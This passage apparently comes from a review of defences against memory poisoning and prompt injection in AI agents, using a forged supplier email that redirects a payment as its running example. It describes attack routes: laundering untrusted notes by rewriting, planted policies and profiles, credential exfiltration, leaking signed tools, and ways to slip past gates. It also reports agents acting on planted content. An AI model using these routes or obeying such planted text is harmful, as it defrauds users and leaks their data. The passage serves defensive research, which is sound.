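Louck modelled the lineage gate on *MemLineage*, whose defenders could fairly object that the original is stronger than the copy. In MemLineage, every new entry lists its parents, the entries and tool results that were in the context when the agent wrote it. Each parent p has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1 for its influence on the new entry c. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, and a new entry takes the worst level among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

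level(c) = max { level(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

Suppose the agent writes its note from the supplier's email (level 3, weight 0.8) and the owner's instruction to keep supplier details current (level 0, weight 0.5). With τ at 0.3, both parents count, so the note gets level 3 and the gate blocks the payment to account 4471.

The simplest weighting gives every parent a weight of 1. The agent's wording then has no effect, so Louck's theorem doesn't cover this setting, at least for summaries. *MemLineage* tests a case much like the supplier's. In one session the agent summarises an outside vendor's document, and in the next it retrieves only the summary. With signatures alone, the summary counted as trusted and the agent sent an email it shouldn't have. MemLineage kept the link to the vendor's document and blocked the email. In live trials with GPT-5.3 Codex, the agent sent the email in 5 of 20 attempts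 without a defence and never with MemLineage, although with so few trials the true rate with MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

With uniform weights, a junk email that happens to be in the context when the agent updates a note about an invoice makes the note untrusted. *MemLineage* can instead have a second language model score each parent's influence, so that the junk email gets a weight near zero and doesn't affect whether the note is trusted. But an attacker can target this scoring, because an entry with no parent above the threshold counts as trusted. In *MemLineage*'s own tests, an attack succeeded when the untrusted parent's weight was 0.2 and the threshold was 0.3.

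Repeated rewriting can have the same effect without any trickery. One of the test schedules starts with a weight of 0.9 and multiplies it by 0.7 at each further step:

w₁ = 0.90, w₂ = 0.63, w₃ = 0.44, w₄ = 0.31, w₅ = 0.22

The untrusted label disappears at the fifth rewrite with a threshold of 0.3, and at the third with a threshold of 0.5. A higher threshold therefore makes the system less safe, though a developer could easily assume the opposite.

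A strict mode closes the gaps *MemLineage* tested. It lowers the threshold, counts any untrusted parent with a positive weight, and refuses sensitive actions that depend on an entry with no recorded parents. That last rule also blocks a reminder the owner typed directly, because that entry has no parents either. Louck found a similar trade-off with three models. Refusing whenever the lineage was unclear cut successful attacks through summaries from 78% to zero, but it also blocked every legitimate action whose lineage was unclear.

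The stricter rule left the tool route at 74%, because the number's recorded parent was in fact a trusted tool. This is probably Louck's best argument against lineage. Xu and colleagues address it by treating "trusted tool" as a description of who sent the output, and giving the output the lowest trust level of anything the tool read. That works if the runtime has a record of what the tool read. But if the company's accounting software imported the forged invoice automatically overnight, the runtime might record only a question from the owner and an answer from a trusted program.

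### Why one bad note shouldn't block every payment

Coarse taint marks the whole context as untrusted, which halved the share of tasks the basic agent completed in the FIDES tests. The best reason to track lineage in detail is to avoid that loss. Suppose the owner asks the agent to pay an electricity bill that came from a trusted source, and the context also contains an unrelated note from a web page. Coarse taint blocks the payment because of the note. MemLineage's gate checks each argument separately, as CaMeL does, and allows the payment because the account and the amount both come from the trusted bill. If the note had led the agent to use a different account, the gate could restore the bill's account, or block the payment if no trusted source gave one.

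*MemLineage* compares coarse taint with checking each argument on 13 legitimate actions that mix trusted and untrusted material. Coarse taint allowed none of the actions. Checking each argument allowed nine and still blocked all 13 of the attacker's values.

This comparison and the zeros in *MemLineage*'s main results come from scripted runs without a language model. The influence scores in the threshold tests were preset, so the tests show what happens if a judge loses track of a source but not how often a real judge would. The benchmark also supplied the trusted bill details, which a company would need to get from its bank or its own files. The evidence for checking arguments separately is therefore better than the evidence for weighting influence.

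### Planted policies and planted contacts

Content can also gain trust from where the agent finds it, without anyone rewording it. Ahad and colleagues built a team of three agents that wrote company reports from a shared document store. The attacker uploaded one document, written like a compliance policy, that called for reports to include customer identifiers the real rules prohibited. In later sessions, agents retrieved it as company guidance. In 59 of 65 valid cases, an agent cited the planted document in its reasoning as its authority for including the identifier.

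The paper's abstract reports no detections by four safety classifiers at 510 checkpoints, but the detailed results show that two general-purpose classifiers caught some of the attack. Llama Guard 3 flagged 20% of the final reports, while WildGuard flagged 30% of them and 14% of the documents on arrival. AprielGuard found nothing in 508 checks, even though its developers trained it on memory poisoning, and Granite Guardian also found nothing.

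Ahad and colleagues then applied a published method for tracing failures in groups of agents to 64 harmful cases, and it attributed all of them to the model. They call this the Misattribution Gap. A company that believed the diagnosis would retrain its model and leave the document in place, and the violations would return. Their claim that nobody could distinguish the two causes using session logs alone seems too strong, since an investigator who read the agents' reasoning would have found the document cited in most cases. The models were also fairly small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters. But the case shows why a stored document needs a record of who uploaded it.

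Agents trust their profile of their owner even more. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, attacked a live copy of OpenClaw connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and a computer's files. In one case they planted a web address in the profile as the owner's backup location. When the agent was later asked to back up its settings, it uploaded login credentials to that address. The agent still treated the credentials as sensitive, but it assumed the owner had already approved the destination.

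Poisoning the profile and similar identity files raised the rate of harmful actions on all four models. The rate rose from 10% to 33% on Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model, and from 27% to 85% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the least resistant. In the supplier's case, the attacker could plant a false telephone number for the supplier's accounts department. An agent that called the number on file to confirm account 4471 would then reach the attacker.

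Wang and colleagues also told the agent to wait for the owner's approval before changing its memory or identity files. The share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87% to 5%, but the share of legitimate changes that got through also fell, from 100% to about 6%. The researchers had matched the two sets of requests in structure and sent their prompts over Telegram, a channel OpenClaw's owners use to talk to it. The models therefore had little besides the wording to identify the changes the owner wanted.

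## Memory systems that tie authority to origin

An agent can safely reword a memory entry repeatedly if the record of the entry's origin is kept where the agent can't edit it. Louck's design, TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable), builds on this idea. When the agent stores an entry, a monitor in the runtime decides what the agent may use it for, and no wording in the entry can change that decision.

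### How TMA-NM sets and raises authority

The monitor goes by the channel an entry came through and ignores its content.

| Where the entry came from | What the agent may use it for |
|---|---|
| An outside source, such as an email or web page | Answers only, with the source attached |
| The agent's own writing | Answers |
| The user or a trusted tool | Answers and consequential actions |

TMA-NM applies Denning's rule to derived entries, so a note about account 4471 has no more authority than the email it came from. Tools are harder to handle because the monitor can't observe what happens inside the company's document converter. It treats the converter's output as trusted only if the converter is on an approved list and every input to that call was trusted. An attachment from a stranger is an untrusted input, so the account number remains untrusted after conversion.

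This inheritance is a kind of lineage, similar to *MemLineage* with full weight on every parent. Louck accepts that a lineage system with tamper-proof origin labels would be a version of TMA-NM. The two approaches therefore differ less than Louck's theorem against lineage suggests.

TMA-NM handles genuine changes of bank through elevation, which lets an untrusted value support an action if at least two independent trusted sources give the same value or the user freshly approves that exact action. Sources count as independent only if they have separate identities and administrators and don't draw on the same data. In one test, Louck had an attacker take over two trusted sources run by the same provider. A monitor that only counted sources let 67% of attacks through, while one that checked for a shared provider let none through. When the attacker took over two sources at unrelated providers,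 each monitor let 67% of attacks through.

The last mechanism is a hash-chained log of every write, elevation and decision. An investigator can use it to find out which channel supplied a bad value, but the log doesn't block anything.

### Paying the supplier, with an honest email and a forged one

In one version of the supplier's email, the supplier has moved to account 7730, and in another, a thief wants the money sent to account 4471.

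| Step | Honest email (7730) | Forged email (4471) |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| The agent makes a note | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| The owner asks for the payment, and the gate reads the payee | 7730 | 4471 |
| The gate looks for untrusted entries behind that payee | Finds the note | Finds the note |
| The gate counts independent trusted sources for the same account | Two: the bank's confirmation and the updated supplier file | None |
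| The gate asks the owner to approve this payment | Not necessary | The owner phones the supplier, then refuses |
| Outcome | Paid | Blocked |

The gate treats the two emails identically until it consults sources outside them. The supplier file will often still show the old account, since the email is what would prompt someone to update it. In that case, only the bank supports 7730, and the owner gets the same question about both emails. An approval covers one tool, account and amount, and can be used only once.

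If the gate finds no untrusted entry behind the payee, it allows the payment without counting sources. This is convenient when the owner typed in the account number, but it also means that if the monitor trusts the accounting software that imported the forged invoice, account 4471 appears to come from a trusted tool and the payment goes through. Louck presents the two-source rule as the safeguard against a single compromised channel, but the gate never applies the rule in this case.

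The gate also has to detect that the payee came from the note. In one of Louck's studies it did this by comparing text, which Louck concedes an attacker could evade by disguising the value. A stronger version would attach the label to the value and carry it through every step, as CaMeL does.

### What the theorems cover

Two further theorems concern TMA-NM itself and use the same small model as Louck's insufficiency theorem, with three memory slots and at most two sessions.

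For the necessity theorem, Louck switched off origin binding, and the checking program found a way for an untrusted entry to authorise a consequential action. Origin binding is therefore necessary within the model, but this does not show that every other design would fail. For the sufficiency theorem, the program explored all 3,270 reachable states of the complete gate and found none in which an untrusted entry authorised an action without two independent sources or a fresh approval.

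A real memory store may have thousands of entries. To extend the result, Louck wrote down an invariant, a condition that should hold in every state. The program then started from every state of the small model that met the condition, including unreachable ones, and confirmed that no single step could break it. Louck argues by hand that the size of the store makes no difference to any of the four possible steps:

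- Storing an entry fills an empty slot, so it can't alter an entry the agent has already acted on.
- Paraphrasing changes an entry's text and derivation record, and the gate reads neither.
- Elevation requires two independent trusted sources.
- Acting requires the gate's condition to hold at that moment.

The argument is persuasive, but partly because the model assumes something that is hard to guarantee in practice, which is that paraphrasing an entry can't change its origin. In a real agent, the runtime has to enforce this every time the agent writes a note.

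All of Louck's guarantees also remain conditional on correctly labelled channels.

### Results, and what happens when a part is missing

No attack succeeded against TMA-NM in the benchmark of laundering routes, but each route was tried 192 times, so the true success rate for any one route could be up to 2%. A second study with the same eight models tested blatant attacks, disguised attacks, and attacks Louck calls "whitebox", in which the attacker knew how TMA-NM worked. None of the 4,032 attempts succeeded against TMA-NM, while attacks on an undefended agent succeeded 31% of the time.

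Louck then removed one mechanism at a time.

| Version | Blatant attacks that succeed | Disguised | Whitebox | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 44% | 28% | 22% | 96% |
| Full TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Without origin binding | 44% | 28% | 22% | 96% |
| Without elevation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| Without the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |

So origin binding provides the security, and elevation recovers the tasks that origin binding alone would block. But the 96% is less impressive than it looks, because the test supplied trusted confirmations for the legitimate tasks that relied on outside information. When Louck tested legitimate actions without such confirmations, TMA-NM referred all of them to the user. It is unclear how often a real company has two independent sources for a routine payment.

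Louck also ran the monitor on top of mem0, the product that turned a passing remark into a plain fact in Kwon's tests. Across six models, attacks succeeded in half of 96 episodes without a defence and in none with TMA-NM. The agent completed the same 95 of 96 legitimate actions with or without the defence. The labels survived mem0's rewriting because the monitor kept them in its own record, which mem0 could not access. This is good evidence that the approach works with existing memory software, though it covers only two attack scenarios.

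TMA-NM also blocked four attacks that other researchers had published. One of them, Trojan Hippo, hides an instruction in an email and later gets the agent to send the user's private data to the attacker. It succeeded 78% of the time against both an undefended agent and Louck's lineage gate, and 44% of the time against a content judge.

TMA-NM does not prevent biased answers, and Louck found that answers remained easy to bias under every defence tested. If the owner asks which account the supplier uses, the agent may well reply 4471. The monitor attaches the source to the answer and relies on the owner to notice it. An owner who misses the source might type 4471 into the next request, and the number would then count as the user's own.

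### Matching authority to risk

Xu and colleagues keep a similar record in their Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF), but the authority an action needs depends on how much harm it could do. The platform, not the model, gives each memory one of six trust levels. From lowest to highest, they are unknown, outside source, trusted tool, user history, user confirmation and system.

| Action | Lowest trust level that allows it |
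|---|---|
| Searching or reading | Outside source |
| Opening a saved workflow or an account page | User history |
| Sending, deleting, buying or changing a password | User confirmation |

The rule applies to each claim in a memory separately:

authority of a claim ≤ lowest authority among the sources that support it

A note in memory might combine payment terms from the owner with an account number from an email. The terms keep the owner's authority, while the account number gets only the email's. The number can gain more authority only if the platform records a confirmation for the same user, target and type of action.

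To find the memories behind a payment, PPMF matches the account number against its records. If the match is partial, ambiguous or missing, it treats every retrieved memory as relevant and applies the lowest trust level among them. This is a safer default than TMA-NM's, which lets a payment through when the gate finds no untrusted entry behind it.

PPMF let no unauthorised high-risk action through in any of the main tests, including one based on 3,680 web pages, and it allowed nearly all the legitimate ones. But in these tests every legitimate action, and no malicious one, came with a recorded user confirmation. Since the gate checks for that record, a perfect score shows little more than that the software applies its rule. The tests of incomplete versions are more informative. When the memories included written descriptions of their sources but no gate checked them, attacks in the synthetic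 tests succeeded 97% of the time with one model and every time with another. A gate without the provenance records stopped the attacks but also blocked every legitimate action in those tests.

Xu and colleagues also tested PPMF with corrupted platform records. About 9% of attacks succeeded when they forged 10% of the confirmations, and about 11% succeeded when they understated the risk of 10% of the actions. Nearly every bad record let an attack through because PPMF has no other check to catch errors in the records. Missing records were safer. When 20% of the provenance was missing, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 81% of legitimate actions.

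*SAFE-Mem* (2026) applies the same principle to a memory that several people share. Each person's statements are authoritative only about that person, so a colleague can't change the owner's payment preferences by mentioning them to the agent.

### Limiting what one note can do

Origin labels help little when the attacker is allowed to write to memory. Sharma's signed entries blocked outsiders but failed against legitimate users who lied, so SMSR has a second component that limits how much any single entry can influence an answer.

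1. The runtime retrieves the 20 signed entries most relevant to the question.
2. It picks five of them at random and has the model answer from those alone. It does this five times, with a new random selection each time.
3. A judge model marks each answer as correct, malicious or neither.
4. SMSR returns an answer that has the most common verdict.

If one of the 20 entries is hostile, each selection has a 5/20, or 25%, chance of including it. The attacker needs it in at least three of the five selections:

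P = 10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104

The attack can therefore succeed at most 10.4% of the time, even if the hostile entry misleads the model every time the model reads it. This limit holds however the entry is worded, which no content filter can guarantee. But the limit rises to 40% with two hostile entries and 68% with three.

In 450 trials with one hostile entry, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time. Sharma also ran an end-to-end test in which the attacker only talked to the agent, and the agent wrote and signed the false entry itself. SMSR cut the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3% in 150 trials. A check modelled on A-MemGuard did about as well as SMSR against a single planted entry, with an attack success rate of 3.8%, but it has no guaranteed limit.

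Answers should be counted by verdict rather than by identical wording, because honest answers vary in their phrasing while the false one tends to repeat. In a small test of 15 scenarios, the most common wording was the attacker's in 93% of cases, and counting verdicts reduced this to 13%. But the judge has to recognise a malicious answer, which is manageable when each scenario comes with a right answer and a wrong one, as Sharma's did, and much harder when no right answer has been recorded.

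The limit also applies to true entries. If only one of the 20 entries gives the supplier's new account, it has only a 10% chance of appearing in most of the selections, so the agent would usually miss a genuine change of bank. Sharma's agent answered 85% of ordinary questions correctly, compared with 90% without this step, but its store held only ten entries, so each had a 50% chance of being in any selection. SMSR suits questions that many entries can answer, which is rarely the case for account numbers.

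### Trust as a ceiling

Provenance can also set an upper limit on how much an entry counts. The memory system in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* stores a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates the probabilities as new statements come in. The reliability r of a statement is

r = min(trust in the channel, confidence of the wording)

Confident wording can't raise r above the channel's rating. Without that ceiling, an authoritative false statement received a reliability of 0.96. With two candidate accounts, each statement in favour of 4471 changes the odds of 4471 as follows:

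new odds = old odds × r / (1 − r)

For a channel rated 0.2, the factor is 0.25, so every repetition makes 4471 less likely. In a simulation, 50 false statements on such a channel never overturned a fact backed by four trusted ones. At a rating of 0.6, the factor is 1.5, and about 30 false statements would outweigh four trusted ones with a reliability of 0.95. The guarantee therefore holds only for channels rated 0.5 or lower. It may be weaker with more candidates, because the formula's break-even rating for n candidate values is 1/n. An attacker who first planted several other false accounts might then get a distrusted channel to count again.

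A genuine correction from a low-rated channel has the same problem. A truthful email about account 7730 would increase the system's confidence in the old account. When true corrections arrived through a channel rated 0.3 in the simulation, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%.

Limiting a memory's authority by its origin works better than adding a provenance score to its ranking. *Utility Under Attack* tested a system that ranked memories by the sum of a provenance score and a similarity score. False statements making up 1.2% of the store cut accuracy on a memory benchmark from 85% to 30%, and the provenance score had no detectable effect on the defence. A false statement that closely matches the question can presumably rank highly despite a low provenance score, because the system adds the two scores.

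### Confirming the exact value

Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, keep untrusted memories away from the planning model altogether. Like FIDES, PerMIT gives that model a placeholder in place of the text. The supplier's payment would go like this:

1. The owner asks for the payment, and the planning model requests the supplier's account.
2. A separate reader model with no tools searches the untrusted memories. The planning model gets a placeholder, which looks the same whether or not the reader found anything.
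3. The planning model calls the payment tool with the placeholder as the payee.
4. The runtime stops the call and shows the owner the exact value, 4471, along with its source and the original request.
5. If the owner accepts, the payment goes out, and 4471 becomes a trusted value for the payment tool.

Every tool result starts out untrusted, even one from the company's own accounting software, so the invoice imported overnight would also lead to a confirmation request. Text that the user pastes in is also untrusted, because only what the user types counts as the user's own.

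Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems. Under the first, Action Integrity, every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed exactly or something the user confirmed exactly, for that tool. The second, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs of the agent with the same typed requests and the same random choices but different untrusted memories:

same display record ⇒ same behaviour

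The display record contains everything the runtime showed at the gate and every decision made there. Under this theorem, a poisoned memory can influence the agent only through what appears at the gate. This also limits the biased answers that TMA-NM allows. An attacker can still put a persuasive value on the screen, and once someone accepts it, the planning model can read it.

The team checked the single-user core of both proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. The proofs cover runs of any length, whereas Louck's machine checks covered a small model. Neither the proofs nor Louck's checks show that a company's installed software matches the model.

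PerMIT's approvals are broader than TMA-NM's. They specify a value and a tool, but not the amount, purpose or date, and the agent can reuse them indefinitely. If the owner approves account 4471 by mistake, the gate won't require approval for that account again, whereas TMA-NM would require it before the next payment.

### Who decides at the gate

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT against Trojan Hippo with four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and with several decision-makers at the gate. Without PerMIT, the attack succeeded between 0% and 80% of the time, depending on the model and memory system.

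| Who decides | Attacks that succeed | Harmless values rejected | Average score on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the gate accepts everything) | 0–10% | 0% | 89–97% |
| A simulated user who is always right | 0% | 0% | 89–97% |
| The agent's own model | 0% | 9–14% | 83–93% |
| A separate model with 2 billion parameters | 0% | 17–26% | 78–87% |
| A separate model with 4 billion parameters | 0% | 8–32% | 71–84% |

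Even with a gate that accepted everything, PerMIT stopped at least 90% of the attacks, so most of the protection came from the rest of the design. The models at the gate therefore had few chances to fail. Jiang and colleagues note that in some cases the reader had already returned something harmless, so the zeros in the table are weak evidence that a model can safely replace the owner. A model at the gate has to judge a value the attacker may have written, which brings back the weakness of content filters at the one point where PerMIT can't tolerate it.

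PerMIT can also pool decisions. Once ten users have confirmed the same item for the same tool, others can use it without being asked. If someone objects, later users form a panel of up to 31, and 20 acceptances reinstate the item while 12 rejections remove it. Suppose honest reviewers catch a bad item 60% of the time, and two of its ten endorsements come from the attacker. The chance that the other eight reviewers all miss it is

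0.4⁸ ≈ 0.07%

Allowing for the panel raises the limit to about 0.9% per attempt, assuming reviewers make mistakes independently. If they all made the same mistakes, the chance would be 40% however many took part.

In the live test, up to 90 agents built a shared store of advice for telecom support. Agents from a single model family explored the tasks, wrote the advice and reviewed it in each run, so the reviewers probably shared many of the writers' blind spots. The researchers submitted 12 hostile entries and none reached the confirmed tier, but 12 is a small sample. The confirmed advice raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on new tasks from 0.65 to 0.80. Unfiltered advice raised it to 0.88, so reviewing seems to have removed some useful material too.

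### How adaptive the attacks were

The attackers in these studies mostly followed fixed scripts. Louck's whitebox attacker knows about TMA-NM and adds phrases claiming that the bank or the finance department has verified the account. Against an undefended agent, these attacks succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 44% for the blatant ones, so someone optimising an attack would have discarded them. They show why one particular trick fails, but they are nothing like the search that broke the twelve defences tested by Nasr and colleagues.

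PPMF's "adaptive" set has 30 malicious cases built from templates, and nobody revised the cases after seeing how the gate responded. Sharma acknowledges that an attacker might learn to write answers that fool SMSR's judge, but didn't test this. Jiang and colleagues simulated nine strategies against PerMIT's voting rules, using reviewers with a preset error rate. They say that searching for text that fools real reviewers "remains an open empirical question".

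The lack of optimisation matters less here than it would for a detector. TMA-NM's gate doesn't read the wording of a note, so better wording can't get past it, and 4,032 failed attempts are hardly stronger evidence than 40. The case for these designs rests on their structure and assumptions. An adaptive test would have to target those assumptions, for example by looking for a channel with the wrong label, a value the gate fails to trace, or a confirmation request that people accept too readily. None of the four teams searched its complete system this way.

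*BMA* (2026) comes closer to testing an adaptive attack. Its attacker is a language model that works backward from a target action to a memory that would cause it, and then to a small edit to an untrusted source that would produce that memory. During preparation, the attacker can see which step failed and repair it. Checking the source's authority at the moment of the tool call "substantially reduces this risk", a more modest result than the zeros from the fixed tests.

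Software bugs can also break a sound design. Jiang and colleagues found one in a defence included in the Trojan Hippo benchmark, which is meant to block outgoing email once the agent has read anything untrusted. When the agent searched its mailbox, one component marked the session as untrusted, but the guard on outgoing email checked a different component that was never updated. With the model GLM-5, two of 20 attacks got through in each of two memory set-ups.

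## When an authentic source is hostile or wrong

An origin label records which channel supplied account 4471, and a signature identifies who signed for it, but neither can show that the account belongs to the supplier. People who hold the fourth view conclude that a system should check what happened as well as who reported it, and should limit the harm a source can do even while it trusts that source.

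### Genuine provenance on hostile software

Software publishers already use provenance records, and an attack in May 2026 showed how the records can mislead. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, supports signed statements of which repository and build process produced a package. On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a family of web-development libraries, all with valid statements. SLSA (2026), the project behind a common standard for such records, describes the attack:

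1. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code from an outside account, and a misconfigured test ran their code with the project's own privileges.
2. Their code planted altered files in a cache that TanStack's release process later reused.
3. When the release process ran, the planted code copied its identity token from memory and used it to sign and publish the packages.

The statements correctly named TanStack's repository, builder and release process, because the attackers had taken over the real ones. A company that accepted packages only from the expected builder would have accepted the attackers' packages too.

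The third level of the SLSA standard requires isolation between builds, which would have blocked the cache attack. But the SLSA specification acknowledges that its controls can't directly stop a producer who intends harm, and npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns that provenance doesn't guarantee a package is free of malicious code.

A crude check of whether the release run succeeded could have caught the attack within minutes, because both runs that published malicious packages had ended in failure. The usual tools verify the provenance statement without checking the run's outcome. This check isn't a complete defence, since a more careful attacker could have let the run finish normally.

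### Did the safety check really run?

Rahman and Kim apply the same idea to forged notes that persuade an agent to skip a safety check. They use the threat model of Karamchandani and colleagues, in which the attacker may have taken over a plug-in with permission to write to the agent's memory. Signing the entries doesn't help, because the plug-in's signature is genuine. When Rahman and Kim kept only signed entries, reworded forgeries succeeded 99% of the time on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and 44% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B. These rates were within a percentage point of those with no defence.

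Their design, Proof-of-Execution Memory (PoEM), leaves the notes alone and keeps a second record. Whenever a safety step runs, the runtime adds an event to a log and computes a tag for it:

mᵢ = HMAC(k, aᵢ ∥ xᵢ ∥ sᵢ ∥ mᵢ₋₁)

Here aᵢ is the action, xᵢ its subject, sᵢ the step number and mᵢ₋₁ the previous event's tag. Only the runtime holds the key k. In the supplier's case, an event might record the action "confirm by phone" with the subject "account 4471".

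Suppose the agent then reads a note that someone has already confirmed the account, and proposes to skip the call. PoEM applies this rule to a safety step S and a subject x:

skip S only if every tag in the log is valid and the log contains an event with action S and subject x; otherwise run S

The rule doesn't use the note's wording, so rewording the note can't affect it. An attacker could delete the newest events from Nguyen and Husain's log without detection, but doing the same here gains the attacker nothing, because a missing event only makes the agent repeat the check.

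None of 300 reworded forgeries succeeded against PoEM on any of the three models, so the true success rate on each is probably below 1.3%. PoEM never refused a skip that a real event supported, in any of the nine combinations of model and task. Rahman and Kim then attacked the log directly. They wrote a fake event without the key, relied on a genuine event for a different subject, and planted a note with the claim that the source was exempt from checking. PoEM blocked all three attacks. A simpler version that ignored the subject and the tags did not stop the first two.

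Like PPMF's perfect scores, these results mainly confirm that the software applies its rule. An agent that always ran the check was equally safe, so PoEM's advantage is the work it saves by skipping some checks, which is considerable when the check is a phone call. Searching a log of 1,000 events takes about 1.5 milliseconds, or 0.12% of the time one model call takes.

PoEM protects only the decisions that a developer has connected to it. If a forged note leads the agent to raise its own payment limit instead of skipping the phone call, PoEM does nothing unless that action also has a check. A logged event also lets the agent keep skipping a step for the same subject indefinitely, so Rahman and Kim recommend an expiry rule where the facts can change. If the log names the subject as "supplier" instead of "account 4471", last year's call about the old account would let the agent skip the call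 about the new one.

The formula also has no field for the result of the check. Suppose the owner phones the supplier, who denies having changed banks. The log shows that the confirmation step ran, so the rule as written would let a later payment to 4471 skip it.

In *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026), a separate program sits between the agent and its tools and signs a receipt for every call that records separately whether the call ran and whether it succeeded. In 40 test calls, the program correctly distinguished normal completion, a tool error, a call rejected before it ran and a crash halfway through. The system was less accurate at matching the agent's prose to the receipts. In 60 live runs, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of the 34 supported ones.

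*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes similar receipts, which reveal, for example, that an agent claimed five results when the tool returned three. But a receipt records only what the tool reported. Maxwell's threat model excludes a server that reports success while lying about what it did.

### A signed tool that leaks

A tool can also do what it reports and something else as well. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, built a document tool with a valid signature and hidden code. In one session, an agent used the tool to summarise personnel and board documents, and later to send an invoice to an outside text-recognition service that the company allowed to see financial documents. The hidden code kept material from the earlier calls and added it to the invoice request. The agent got the correct text back, and the confidential material went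 to a permitted destination.

The researchers tried this against MCPGuard-Dynamic, Meta's defence for MCP tools, which restricts the files a tool may open and the addresses it may contact. The leak succeeded in all three trials under each of seven configurations. In the four configurations with controls in the operating system's kernel, MCPGuard did block a tool that sent data straight to an unlisted address. Aun and colleagues don't consider the leak a bug, since MCPGuard is meant to control only where a tool may send data, not which data it sends.

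The researchers also had a language model write 91 working variants of a leaking tool. A list of permitted addresses would stop all 71 that sent data to the attacker's own server, but none of the 20 that used a permitted address. Inspecting tools before installation also did poorly. Of 52 malicious releases, a code scan flagged only one after the researchers had obfuscated the code, and a short trial run with decoy data flagged 28.

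### Copies that hold only what they may send

Aun and colleagues' remedy doesn't require anyone to judge the tool's code. It controls which data the code can reach. Each item x has a set of labels ℓ(x), and each destination d has a set of labels c(d) that it may see. An item may go to a destination only if

ℓ(x) ⊆ c(d)

so that every label on the item is among those the destination may see. Each call then works as follows:

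1. When the company installs the tool, the runtime checks its signature and starts a clean process that never receives user data.
2. For each call, the runtime works out which items each declared destination may see, and groups destinations with the same permissions.
3. It makes one copy of the clean process for each group and gives the copy only that group's items.
4. A broker outside the tool delivers a request only if it comes from the copy that serves that destination.
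5. The runtime discards the copies when the call ends.

Suppose a tool call uses an invoice and a salary sheet. The agent is allowed to see both, but the text-recognition service is allowed to see only the invoice. The first copy of the tool receives only the invoice and sends its request to the service. The second copy receives both documents and returns the result to the agent. If the second copy also tries to contact the service, the broker blocks the request and compares it with the first copy's. A mismatch may be a sign of hidden code, which the runtime can test for by running the tool again. A tool that needs to keep data between calls has to store it through the broker, which keeps a separate compartment for each permission level.

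The runtime creates copies in advance for the destinations a tool declares, even if the tool never contacts them. Creating a copy only on contact would save work, but the hidden code could then signal by choosing whether to make contact. In a test with a 64-bit secret, the outside service recovered all 64 bits when the runtime created copies on contact and none when it created them in advance.

The main test used 51 attack cases, with three runs of each.

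| Protection | Runs with a detected leak, out of 153 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check | 114 | 74.5% |
| Signature check and labels on replies | 108 | 70.6% |
| The same, with limits on files and destinations | 51 | 33.3% |
| The same, with a fresh process for every call | 15 | 9.8% |
| One disposable copy per call, holding every item | 9 | 5.9% |
| Disposable copies holding only permitted items | 0 | 0% |

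Clearing the tool's memory between calls stopped most of the leaks that got past the limits on destinations. The last nine stopped only when the runtime gave each destination its own copy of the tool. Aun and colleagues wrote all the attacks themselves. They detected leaks by searching for planted marker strings in several encodings, so they could have missed leaks that used an unusual encoding.

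Their proof covers any encoding. It shows that what a destination receives can't depend on the contents of any item it isn't allowed to see. The proof assumes that:

- the copies have no way out except through the broker
- the clean process holds no user data
- the operating system, the broker, the signature check and the company's labels are all correct
- function names, item names and ordinary arguments are public
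- a server's reply may contain anything that server is allowed to see.

A secret in a file name would therefore be unprotected. The proof also doesn't cover timing, so a tool could still signal slowly by varying when it sends requests.

A call that needs one copy takes 10–49 milliseconds, and one that needs three takes about 97. In the test's ordinary session, 31 of 33 calls needed only one. A typical task for an agent running on Qwen3-32B took 2.04 seconds, compared with 1.81–1.97 under the other protections, and the agent completed all seven tasks. Each installed tool also uses about 12 megabytes of memory while idle. The runtime can't copy a tool that runs on someone else's server, so it has to treat each of the tool's replies as if it contained everything that server may access, which blocks some legitimate uses.

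The design addresses only the disclosure of secrets. Suppose the company's accounting tool is hostile and returns account 4471 instead of the correct account, 1182. The tool has disclosed no secrets, so the copies don't stop the payment.

### Two sources and one false record

Systems that enforce provenance can guard against the hostile accounting tool by applying the two-source rule from Louck's design to every payment, including those with no untrusted entry behind the account number. If the accounting tool gives account number 4471 but the bank gives 1182, only one source supports 4471, so the gate refuses the payment.

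In Louck's tests, an attacker who controlled one trusted source never got past a gate that required two, and an attacker who controlled two never got past a gate that required three. Requiring more sources is good protection against an attacker who has to break into each one.

A false record can spread to several systems after a single break-in. Suppose a thief writes from a supplier's real mailbox and a clerk enters the thief's account number, 4471, in the company's supplier file. That night, the company's software uploads its list of payees to the bank. The next morning, the agent finds 4471 in both the supplier file and the bank's list of approved payees. Different organisations run the two systems, with different logins and administrators, so a monitor that compares those details counts two independent sources and releases the payment, even though both entries come from the same email.

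Louck's rule excludes sources that draw on the same data, but the monitor checks each source's administrative domain, which doesn't reveal the overnight upload. Louck calls such hidden dependencies the residual risk and suggests mapping them. Requiring three sources wouldn't help if the third also imports the supplier file.

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that no rule can reliably detect this problem from the reports alone. Suppose the account is either 4471 or 1182, with even odds at the start, and each source is right 70% of the time. Two sources say 4471. If the second copied the first, the chance that they are right is still 70%. If they are independent, it is

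0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84.5%

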